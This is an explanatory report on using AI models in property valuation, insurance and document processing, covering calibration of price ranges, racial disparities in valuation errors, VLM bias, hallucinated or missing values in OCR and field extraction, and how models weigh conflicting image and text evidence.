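When the researchers asked the models for a figure directly, many of the predictions across measures clustered around the city average. Such a model would overvalue cheap areas and undervalue expensive ones. More street photographs helped, but the satellite image added almost nothing. Its resolution was 4.7 metres per pixel, so a roof measuring 14 metres by 10 would cover about three pixels by two. These results concern areas, so they don't show how well a model would value a single house from pictures of its rooms.

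### Price ranges from text-only models

A lender also needs to know how far an estimate might be off. Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, using language models that received only text. They gave each model a description of a home and the prices of ten others, five nearby and five with similar features. They asked the model to estimate the home's price, then to give a range that should contain the true price 90% of the time.

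The table shows how often the range contained the price, for about 1,000 homes in each place. The Barcelona prices are asking prices. LightGBM's ranges came from conformal prediction, which sets their width from the model's past errors.

| Model | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
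| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| LightGBM | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

The language models' ranges were far too narrow. In King County, which includes Seattle, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were about $98,000 wide on average, compared with $316,000 for LightGBM. A loan officer who saw only the ranges would probably trust GPT-4o-mini more, although its ranges missed the true price almost two-thirds of the time.

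GPT-4o-mini's price estimates were much better than its price ranges. Its average error in King County was 18.6%, against 13.8% for LightGBM, and adding a market report and using ten nearby homes reduced it to 13.9%. Beijing was the exception, with an average error of 41% against LightGBM's 11%. Prices there changed quickly, and the language models made poor use of dates and locations. Photographs would not obviously fix either weakness, since they show little about recent price changes. The models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may do better, but a lender should check their ranges against actual sale prices before relying on them.

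### Larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods

An automated valuation model (AVM) can be accurate on average and still much less accurate for some groups of homeowners. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024), published by the US housing department, compared one company's AVM estimates with 2018 sale prices in Atlanta and Memphis. The average error was 36.3% of the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-White ones. The company is anonymous, and the study describes AVMs as using property characteristics, local market information and price trends, so it is best read as evidence about models that do not use photographs.

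Most of the gap in percentage error arises because homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are cheaper. The average home in the sample was worth about $128,000 in majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,000 in majority-White ones. An error of $20,000 is 16% of the first figure and 6% of the second. In dollars, the AVM's errors were smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods. When Zhu and colleagues compared homes of similar value, the gap in percentage error fell from 21 points to 4.8. It fell further, to 3.6 points, after they also allowed for neighbourhood differences such as income and how much prices varied.

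The study found no systematic undervaluation. The AVM was too high for some homes and too low for others, so the disparity was in the size of its errors. That can still hurt owners, for example when a low estimate stops a family from refinancing. (A US quality-control rule for AVMs also covers discrimination.)

Accounting for condition barely changed the racial gap in the AVM's error, which went from 3.6 points to 3.5, even though homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were more likely to look run-down. The error was 4.35 points larger for homes in poor condition than for similar homes in good condition. The exterior condition ratings came from CAPE Analytics, a company that uses computer vision to assess aerial photographs.

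This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes photographs will make valuations fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues used the ratings to explain the errors of an existing AVM, but didn't measure its errors again with the ratings as an input. The ratings also covered only the outside of the home, and a photograph of a renovated kitchen might help most in neighbourhoods where houses on the same street differ widely.

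### What is known about bias in models that see images

Researchers have measured bias in vision-language models on other tasks, and those results make bias in home valuation plausible. *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues, introduces MultiBBQ, a test that uses computer-generated pictures of people who differ in gender, race, religion or age. In one part, a model is shown two people and asked, for example, which of them uses drugs. Nothing in the picture answers the question, so the correct response is "unknown".

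When given only the picture, GPT-5 gave the stereotyped answer 1.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the compact model that Fullerton Health uses to read medical claims, did so 31.6% of the time, and its 3-billion-parameter version 52.3%. Larger models in the same family were generally less biased, and compressing a model to make it cheaper to run generally made it less fair.

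Chen and colleagues then replaced the pictures with blank images and asked the same questions. Most of the 28 models were more biased with the pictures of people than with the blank images, so the pictures added to whatever bias was already in the language model. Telling the models to be fair helped most of the open ones but lowered GPT-5's fairness score, which also counts refusals to answer when the evidence is clear.

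None of these pictures showed a home being valued, but listing photographs can contain family portraits, religious objects or a wheelchair ramp, and a model could use them to guess who lives there. A direct test would use counterfactual pairs, which are two copies of the same photographs that differ only in the family portrait on the wall. If the condition grade or the price changed by more than it normally varies between runs, the portrait would be the cause. A lender could run this test on a few hundred homes without knowing the race of any owner.

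The portrait test would not catch every kind of unfairness. A model might treat the portraits identically and still make larger errors on older houses or poorly lit photographs, which could be more common in some neighbourhoods. The lender would have to compare the model's estimates with sale prices, as Zhu and colleagues did, to find those errors.

### Roofs judged from the air

Home insurers use aerial photographs to judge whether roofs are likely to leak or blow off in a storm, without sending an inspector to each one. The result can affect whether they renew a policy. American homeowners have disputed non-renewals that relied on such photographs, for example because the picture was out of date or because the insurer mistook stains for damage. Some state regulators have responded with guidance on how insurers may use aerial images.

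According to Zhu and colleagues, CAPE Analytics produces its ratings by applying computer vision to high-resolution photographs taken from aeroplanes. A vision-language model could also read the owner's documents and write an explanation, which this image-only system doesn't do.

The rating covers everything visible on the property, including the roof, yard, driveway and debris. It is also relative, so "excellent" means that a property is among the best 5% and "severe" that it is among the worst 2%. A rating like this suits a study of neighbourhoods, but it would be a poor reason for an insurer to drop a customer. Junk in the yard could lower the grade of a house with a new roof, and a property near the bottom of the ranking may have a roof that doesn't leak. An insurer would need a separate score for the roof, checked against inspections or later claims.

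Image resolution also limits what a model can detect. If each pixel covers a square 7.5 centimetres wide, a missing strip of shingles 90 centimetres long and 15 wide would cover 12 pixels by 2, which a good detector might find. A hail dent 3 centimetres across would cover less than a fifth of one pixel. Moss, a shadow or a patch of newer shingles could be much easier to see than the dent and do far less harm.

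Because failing roofs are rare, most of the roofs that an accurate detector flags can still be sound. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 homes, 200 of which have failing roofs, and its detector finds 90% of the failing roofs but also flags 3% of the sound ones. It flags 180 failing roofs and 294 sound ones, so 62% of the flagged roofs are sound. If the insurer inspects all 474 flagged homes, it makes 294 unnecessary visits. If it refuses to renew their policies without inspecting them, 294 households with sound roofs have to look for new insurance.

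The photograph also has to show the right house at the right time. Zhu and colleagues matched ratings to sales by coordinates, parcel number and date, and succeeded for 98% of homes in Atlanta but 90% in Memphis. Researchers can leave out the unmatched homes, but an insurer has to decide about every customer, and a loose match could lead it to assess a neighbour's roof instead of the customer's.

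Such errors could affect some neighbourhoods more than others. In Atlanta, 46% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods had a poor or severe exterior rating, compared with 34% in majority-White ones. If an insurer dropped every home with those ratings, a larger share of customers in majority-Black neighbourhoods would lose their cover, even if every rating was correct. The study didn't test whether the ratings are also wrong more often in those neighbourhoods, because it had no inspections to compare them with.

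Owners can often correct a mistake about a roof if the insurer shows them the aerial photograph and its date. Someone who replaced the roof after the photograph was taken can send the roofer's invoice. An insurer that receives thousands of such replies may well use a vision-language model to read them.

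## Reading invoices, forms and damaged scans

Insurers and lenders usually receive roofers' invoices, garage estimates and bank statements as images of text. Vision-language models (VLMs) often read these pages more accurately than older software, but their mistakes are harder to notice because a wrong amount tends to look plausible. VLMs also drop entries from long lists and put correct values in the wrong fields. On badly damaged scans, they can be no more accurate than older software.

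### A smudged total

A traditional optical character recognition (OCR) program such as Tesseract identifies characters mainly by their shapes. When a stain covers a character, the program often returns a stray symbol. A VLM also uses the surrounding text, so it can fill the gap with a plausible substitution, a wrong value that fits the context.

Suppose coffee has covered the 8 in the driver's repair estimate of $1,840.00. The insurer's software checks that every amount is formatted with a dollar sign, correctly placed commas and two digits after the decimal point. The outputs below are invented but typical.

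| Reader | Output | Format check |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | $1,&40.00 | Stops it |
| VLM | $1,340.00 | Lets it through |

A clerk who sees "$1,&40.00" looks at the page and phones the garage. Nobody has a reason to question $1,340.00, so the insurer underpays the driver by $500. The format check isn't a complete safeguard for older software either, because an OCR program can also take a damaged 8 for a clean 3. (Adding up the lines of the estimate might expose either error.)

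VLMs sometimes replace text even when it is legible. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages of web text, printed the pages clearly and had 15 systems transcribe them. In one version they shuffled the middle letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". When the traditional programs Tesseract and docTR got a shuffled English word wrong, they never restored the original word. The document-reading VLM olmOCR-2 restored it in 58.6% of its errors, and GPT-5.4-mini in 24%. olmOCR-2 misread about 5% of the shuffled words, so it "corrected" nearly 3% of all shuffled words. Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word, so this behavior isn't inherent to VLMs.

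The researchers also looked inside a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. It directed more attention to shuffled words than to intact ones, which suggests it hadn't simply overlooked the change. It restored the original only when its internal representation of the shuffled word stayed close to that of the real one. It restored short words most often and never restored words of eight letters or more. It also never turned random letters into a real word, presumably because no familiar word was close enough. Amounts may be riskier, since almost any digit gives a believable number, but Lee and colleagues didn't test them separately.

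A few odd words can also cause a model to misread the rest of the page. Shuffling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words from 0.4% to 2.9%.

### What a character error rate can hide

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate (CER):

CER = (characters replaced + characters left out + characters added) ÷ characters on the page

If a VLM reads a 1,900-character repair estimate and gets only one digit of the total wrong, its character error rate (CER) is 1 ÷ 1,900, or about 0.05%. If an OCR program gets 38 characters wrong in the garage's address and small print, its CER is 2%. The VLM scores much better, but only its error changes the payment. CER can also exceed 100%, because added characters count as errors. A model that gets stuck repeating a phrase and adds 3,800 characters to this page has a CER of at least 200%.

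In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues found both kinds of problem in 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive. The archive dates mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and the pages are black-and-white microfilm scans with heavy noise and other defects. They compared four traditional OCR programs, ten VLMs built for documents and three general-purpose VLMs. They used only models that could run on local computers, because the archive is sensitive.

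| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 made less than a third as many character errors as DocTR, the best traditional program. Its mean error was slightly worse than DocTR's because it failed badly on a few pages. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page, and others repeated text endlessly, often after a long row of dots. Invoices and forms often have such rows between a label and its value.

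Gardella and colleagues treat unsupported text as a hallucination only if it is plausible. Under this definition, mistaking a damaged "e" for a "c" is an ordinary recognition error, while adding a plausible word that isn't on the page is a hallucination. They read the transcriptions and described recurring failures with examples but didn't count hallucinations, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

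The examples are still worrying for anyone who pays claims. One patch of a page contained no readable text, and the prompt told the models to mark such places as illegible and not to invent anything. Most of the VLMs shown produced words anyway, and the words differed between models. Some models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. Some also replaced one person or country with another, mostly in legible text.

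Replacing one short name with another barely changes the character error rate (CER) of a full page, but on an invoice it could send the money to the wrong person. Gardella and colleagues therefore suggest scoring names, dates and identifiers separately. An insurer could do the same with payees, dates and totals.

### Training a model to leave gaps

When a digit is unreadable, the safest answer is to leave it blank. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a test of whether models do this. Its 400 questions cover images such as identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers located the individual characters of each answer, then blurred or covered some of them.

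A model had to copy every character a person could still recognise, including damaged ones, and leave a space for any that nobody could read. The right answer for the coffee-stained estimate would be "$1, 40.00", which a format check would reject. Refusing to read any of the amount would be just as safe for an insurer, but it would lose marks on this test for the digits that were still clear.

The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the answers matched the correct text. The average also includes a third score, for the complete answer.

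| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before training | 20.02 | 24.19 | 21.53 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after fine-tuning | 49.65 | 57.25 | 52.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 58.05 |

He and colleagues first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on examples that reasoned through which characters were visible. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. Training favours the answers that beat the group's average:

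advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The researchers rewarded the model for its handling of clear characters, damaged characters and the complete answer. When they rewarded only clear characters, the score on damaged ones was 44.15 instead of 61.34. A model trained only to read clean invoices may therefore learn little about when to leave an unreadable character blank.

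The training clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The small and 72-billion-parameter versions of the untrained Qwen model have identical results in every column, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The untrained model's score of 20 on clear characters is also suspiciously low for a model that reads ordinary documents well. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format. The training data also included receipts from WildReceipt, one of the collections used for the test. Learning to leave gaps didn't make the model noticeably worse at ordinary reading tasks.

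These models are all old now, but the problem remains. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey published in November, still lists hallucination and omission among the limits of models that generate text from documents, particularly when compression or low resolution removes visual detail.

### Invented, missing and misplaced values

Insurers usually need field extraction rather than a full transcription. In field extraction, a system reads named values, such as the total and the date, into a structured record. The system can get these values wrong even when every character is legible.

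| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The invoice has no number, and the model returns "INV-20417" | Searching the page for the value |
| Omission | The invoice lists 60 items, and the model returns 40 | Counting the items |
| Value in the wrong field | The model returns the subtotal as the total | Reading the label beside the value |

Models are particularly at risk of inventing a value when a form requires one. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a study of receipts, found that Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none. When the total was missing, models added up the items themselves and sometimes got the sum wrong. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on receipts more often left fields out or misread digits. An invented invoice number is harder to notice than an empty field, and it could stop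 an insurer from spotting that it has paid the same invoice before.

Values in the wrong field are hard to catch because they do appear on the page. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on bank cheques in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 990 dates, only 304 of them correct. The model found almost every correct date but also returned other text that looked like dates. Fine-tuned Qwen models matched or beat the commercial systems because they learned to copy only the part of the cheque that holds the date.

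*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) shows a worse case on an oil regulator's form, where dotted lines connect the labels to the figures. Gemma 4 26B skipped one figure and moved the ones after it down a line. It gave the total water received as 11,510 barrels, the figure from the line above, instead of 60,922. A model that made the same mistake on a repair estimate could report the cost of paint as the cost of labour.

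### Missing entries in long lists

ExtractBench tests field extraction on 370 documents with 4,869 pages, ranging from receipts to bankruptcy filings. Each system receives a document and a list of fields, and must leave a field empty if the document has no value for it. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems in June and July 2026. They work for LlamaIndex, whose product ranked first, so they have an interest in the ranking. The documents and scoring code are public, so others can check the ranking.

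The main score is F1, as in the property-tax test. Its two parts are precision, the share of returned values that are correct, and recall, the share of expected values that the system returned correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average precision of 83.7% and an average recall of 26.5%, so most of the items it returned were correct, but it missed nearly three quarters of those it should have returned. If a family sent its insurer a list of 400 things lost in a fire, the model would return about 106 of them correctly at that recall. A clerk who checked only the returned items against the list would find few mistakes, and the insurer would pay for about a quarter of the family's lost belongings.

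Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing entries to limits on how much a system can process in one pass. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every VLM scored below 10%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, an agent that can write and run programs to work through a file, scored 87.8%, and LlamaIndex's best product scored 95.9%. Across all the documents, Claude Code cost 16.2 cents a page and LlamaIndex's product 8.1 cents, compared with about 1 cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

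Scores differ between document types mostly because of the lists the documents contain. The table shows average F1 scores for two VLMs and LlamaIndex's best product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus.

| Documents | Number | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | LlamaExtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, receipts, bills and similar | 20 | 98.2% | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| Car valuation reports | 27 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
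| Mortgage closing disclosures | 6 | 94.7% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Healthcare payments and event logs | 15 | 74.5% | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Legal filings and creditor lists | 10 | 58.3% | 58.8% | 96.7% |

An insurer would gain little accuracy from using the specialised product on an ordinary invoice. The case for it is much stronger for long hospital bills or lists of household contents.

### Linking a value to its place on the page

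By default, the VLMs and coding agents in ExtractBench didn't mark where their values came from, so they scored zero for grounding. The best specialised system, again LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4% for giving one with a box around the right words.

The box test is strict, so the 46.4% result understates how useful the boxes would be to a clerk. The system's box must overlap the correct one by at least half, measured the same way as for car damage. If a number is 60 pixels wide and 15 tall, and the system marks the whole table cell around it, 120 by 25, the overlap is 900 ÷ 3,000, or 0.3. The box fails the test, although a clerk would find the number immediately. A page reference alone is less helpful on a dense invoice, where the same page may hold a subtotal, a tax amount and a total.

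### Whether the advantage survives a poor scan

*Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain for a VLM in business documents. It uses 98,600 images of 16 kinds of certificate and licence from a Chinese bidding platform, many with official seals, watermarks or distortions from photography. A pipeline of OCR followed by a trained text-extraction model reached an F1 score of 68.08%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 86.43% without training on these documents, and 93.65% after fine-tuning.

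Much of that gain depended on the prompt. The 86.43% came from a system that first identified the type of document and then gave the VLM instructions and examples for that type. With one long prompt covering all 16 types, the same VLM scored 68.42%, almost the same as the older pipeline. Li and colleagues don't report results by image quality, although they warn that the model tends to produce plausible but incorrect values when documents are blurred or partly covered.

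Some of the advantage also comes from understanding the text, which doesn't require a model that sees the page. In the cheque test, GPT-4.1 did about as well with text from an OCR program as with the image, scoring 0.77 for dates with the text and 0.79 with the image. Fixed search patterns applied to OCR text scored only 0.16. An insurer whose old system performs badly may therefore need a better way to find the fields more than a better way to read the characters.

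A VLM can look safer on artificially damaged documents than it is on real scans. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested a question-answering system on clean digital documents that had been turned into poor scans. The system answered 75.6% of questions correctly when a VLM read the pages and 24.4% when Tesseract read them. On genuine scans, the system with the VLM answered only 17.6% correctly. Those documents were dirtier, but also longer and more complicated, so scan quality explains only part of the drop.

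Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested 18 models and pipelines on damaged images and found that the ones more accurate on clean images weren't necessarily more robust. Performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a test on the script used for Hindi, blurring raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.58% to 111.8% but barely changed the rates for general-purpose Qwen models and EasyOCR, a traditional program.

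Traditional OCR software can still be more accurate than VLMs if it is trained on documents like the ones it will read. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with two OCR programs on old printed books. Kraken, which its developers had trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 3.1% in Arabic, against 10.5% for the best VLM. In Ancient Greek, Kraken and the best VLM tied at 4.1%. Tesseract, which had no such training, did worst in Arabic. Only the VLMs repeated themselves endlessly or produced Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Training a program like Kraken is more practical for an insurer that receives the same few forms every day than for one that receives invoices from thousands of garages.

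Banks can also combine OCR with a VLM. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) tested this on documents used to check customers' identity and background. Giving a VLM the whole file at once produced the lowest accuracy in every configuration. The highest accuracy, 87.27%, came from a pipeline that ran OCR before passing material to MiniCPM-o-2.6, a compact VLM. MiniCPM-o-2.6 also beat the much larger Gemma 3 27B in the same pipeline, so a bank with long scanned files may gain more from splitting the work into stages than from using a larger model.

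## When the photograph and the written account disagree

Suppose a driver writes that a van reversed into her parked car and crushed the rear left door, but her photograph shows that door intact. In a modality conflict like this, the image supports one answer and the text another. VLMs often choose one answer without mentioning the conflict. In tests, the source they follow depends on how clear each one is, how heavily the model weights it, and which comes last.

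### Why an adjuster wants to see the conflict

A damage detector that receives only the photograph can miss a dent, but the driver's account can't change its result. A language model that receives only the written claim can't check it against the photograph, so if the driver reports a crushed door, the model treats that as fact. Either system can be wrong about the damage, but neither can rely on the wrong source when the two disagree, because each receives only one.

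An insurer that runs one system on the photograph and another on the written account might get "rear left door: intact" from the first and "rear left door: crushed" from the second. A simple rule can compare the two records and send the file to an adjuster. A VLM that receives the photograph and the account together may return only "replace rear left door", with no record that the door looked intact in the photograph.

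The adjuster needs to know that the photograph and the written account disagree, because the possible causes call for different responses. The driver may have confused left and right, uploaded a picture from before the accident, or invented the damage. Or the door may look fine but no longer open because the hinge is bent. A phone call or a second photograph would often show which it is, but the adjuster has no reason to ask for either if the model reports a single confident answer.

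### A formula for which source the model follows

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tried to predict which source a model would follow. They collected 2,765 examples in which a picture and a short passage support different answers to a question. The pictures are 1,000 document scans, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 real-world scenes. In one example, the scan shows the invoice number 100001 and the passage gives it as 52479. The researchers count neither answer as correct because they wanted to know only which one the model favors.

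They then varied the reliability of each source independently. They blurred the picture at six levels, starting from no blur, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passage with random ones, also at six levels. Each example therefore has 36 versions. The main test used four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

For each version, the researchers calculated a score s from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

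s = ln(probability of the text's answer ÷ probability of the image's answer)

A positive score favours the text, a negative score favours the image, and zero is a tie. (The researchers averaged over the tokens in each answer so that longer answers wouldn't lose out.) They predicted the score with this formula:

s = bT·eT + bV·eV + p

- p is the model's starting preference, the score when it receives the question with no picture and no passage.
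- eT is the text evidence, the amount by which the passage alone moves the score away from p.
- eV is the visual evidence, the amount by which the picture alone moves the score. It is usually negative, because the picture supports the other answer.
- bT and bV are the weights that the model gives to the text and the picture when it has both.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If two pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known, their effects on the log-odds add, and an ideal observer would give both a weight of 1. Barua and colleagues measured p, eT and eV separately for every example and fitted only the two weights, which stay the same for a given model and type of picture.

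To test the formula, they fitted the weights on versions with at most one damaged source, then predicted the scores of new examples with both sources damaged. The predictions explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.69 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

Simpler rules predicted the models' answers less well. R² was 0.22 to 0.35 lower for a rule that used only the source that made the model more confident, and 0.14 to 0.32 lower for one that gave both sources a weight of 1. The models evidently blend the two sources, but not with the weights an ideal observer would use. The weights also worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the picture instead of blurring it and made the passage vaguer instead of scrambling it.

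Document images were especially sensitive to blur. Qwen3.5-4B tended to favour the image's answer when the scan was clean, but even the mildest blur made it favour the text's answer. This shift was more abrupt than with other kinds of picture, probably because a document's answer depends on fine print that blur quickly destroys.

The small size of the images made this worse. Barua and colleagues shrank every picture to about 276,000 pixels, so a 2 mm digit on an A4 page would be about 4 pixels tall, and the mildest blur had a radius of 2 pixels. The digit would still be readable with the same blur on a sharper, larger scan. But if an insurer's software shrinks a slightly blurred invoice, the model may take the amount from the customer's covering message instead.

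### The crushed door in numbers

This example applies the formula to the driver's door, using invented values. Suppose the text supports "crushed" and the photograph supports "intact". Her account is clear, so eT = 2, which multiplies the odds of "crushed" by about 7. The photograph is even clearer, so eV = −3, which divides those odds by about 20. The model also starts with a slight bias toward "crushed", p = 0.5, perhaps because people who make claims usually have damage.

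| Photograph | Text weight | Image weight | Score s | Chance of "crushed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (eV = −3) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Clear (eV = −3) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Blurred (eV = −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Blurred (eV = −1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 | 89% |

With a clear photograph and equal weights, the model favours "intact", but weights of 1.2 and 0.8 make it favour "crushed" on the same evidence. That ratio of 1.5 is realistic, since Barua and colleagues found a ratio of 1.45 or 1.56 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on everyday photographs, depending on how they degraded the pictures and passages.

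When the photograph is blurred, the text determines the decision with either set of weights. That is reasonable up to a point, because an unclear photograph should have less influence, but an adjuster would still prefer to ask for a better one.

The combined score also doesn't show how strongly the sources disagree. In the first row, the account alone would score 2.5 and the photograph alone −2.5, but together they score −0.5. A file with no useful account (eT = 0) and a poor photograph (eV = −1) also scores −0.5. The insurer should question the driver in the first case and request a new photograph in the second, but to tell the two cases apart it would have to run the model on each source separately.

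### "Blind faith in text" and the contrary findings

The earlier view was that VLMs trust text too much, which Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) called "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*. They tested ten models on pictures accompanied by true, false or irrelevant passages. For document images with false passages, they counted how often a model followed the text when given both, using only the questions where its text-only and image-only answers differed.

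| Model | Followed the false text | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 88% | 53.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3% | 87.0% | 84.6% |

All of these models are old, but they varied widely in how much false text misled them. "Blind faith" is a fair description of LLaVA-NeXT-7B but not of Claude Sonnet, which lost hardly any accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B could read the documents better than either, yet it lost a third of its accuracy when given a false passage. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on clean documents will resist a wrong figure in a customer's letter.

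Other researchers soon found models with the opposite bias. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models pictures with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and asked either what was in the picture or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did far worse when asked about the caption, and when they were wrong, they usually named the object in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL had the reverse problem on two sets of small pictures but handled both questions fairly evenly on the others.

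The difficulty of the question also affects which source a model follows. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) tested five models on mismatched pairs that included graphs, equations and photographs. Models tended to follow the text on easy questions and the image on harder ones. For example, they used the written equation to find the root of a straight line, but relied increasingly on the plotted curve for more complicated polynomials, where the picture marked the roots in red.

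In the newest of these studies, *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that even the effect of poor legibility depends on the task. They first gave models one arithmetic problem as an image and a different one as text, then made one or the other harder to read. Five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged image. They then paired 229 charts with written reports that contradicted them, and all six models reacted more strongly when the chart was damaged than when the report was. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed the same pattern on the charts. The pattern also held for the six open models when a picture of a plain table replaced each chart. A repair estimate with a covering letter is more like the table and report than the two arithmetic problems, so the legibility of the scan probably matters more than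 typing errors in the letter.

The formula can fit most of these results because it treats the strength of the evidence separately from the weight the model gives it. In Barua and colleagues' examples, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence on clean inputs. The passage stated its answer, while the model had to work out an answer from the picture. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time even if it gives the picture more weight.

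Qwen3.5-4B did this on real-world scenes. It gave the picture a weight of 0.707 and the text only 0.477, but the text evidence averaged 4.768, while the opposing visual evidence averaged 1.653. The text therefore added 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 to the score, and the picture subtracted 0.707 × 1.653 = 1.17. On document scans, the two contributions were almost equal, at 2.36 and 2.48, which helps explain why a little blur could change the outcome.

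The shift that Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw on harder questions could have the same cause. A complicated equation may give the model weaker text evidence than a simple one, even if the weights stay the same. The weights might also change, but nobody has measured the evidence in those examples to find out.

The formula is less helpful for predicting a model's behavior on a new task. Barua and colleagues fitted separate weights for each kind of picture, and the ratio of text weight to image weight in Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on everyday photographs. An insurer that measured the weights on invoices would have to measure them again on photographs of car damage. The ratio was more consistent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Fullerton Health uses to read medical claims. It stayed between 0.97 and 1.03, so the model weighted text and pictures almost equally.

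A separate test of the same additive rule, in *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026), supports the general picture. It estimated the ratio of text weight to image weight in four open models, which ranged from 0.68 for InternVL3 to 1.32 for a very small LLaVA model. With a clean picture and a correct document, each model answered more than 92% of questions correctly. When the document was false, the models switched to its false answer on 35% to 71% of the questions they had answered correctly, which suggests that much of their accuracy on clean inputs came from the document.

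Basavaraj and Chandel also measured how often a model's starting preference decides its answer. They matched examples in pairs, so that if one had a picture of a cat and a text about a dog, the other had the reverse. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, so it was following neither source consistently. A one-way test would count half of these answers as following the text. An insurer could check for this by pairing a written account of a crushed item with a photograph of it intact, then testing the reverse. A model that answers "crushed" both times is biased toward reporting damage, regardless of which source shows it.

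### Whether models report a conflict

Models often fail to point out a contradiction if nobody asks them to look for one. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 questions with deliberate flaws, including 284 in which the text contradicted the image. The models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time on average, across all types of flaw, some of which are much more obvious than a contradiction.

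The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on contradictions, combining how often it noticed the problem with how well it explained and handled it. The average was 21. Qwen3-VL-235B did best with 51.3, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.2, and GPT-5.2 scored 10.7. The test also included contradictions between two images and within one text, and its questions came mostly from school and university subjects, so the scores are only a rough guide to how models would handle a case like the crushed door.

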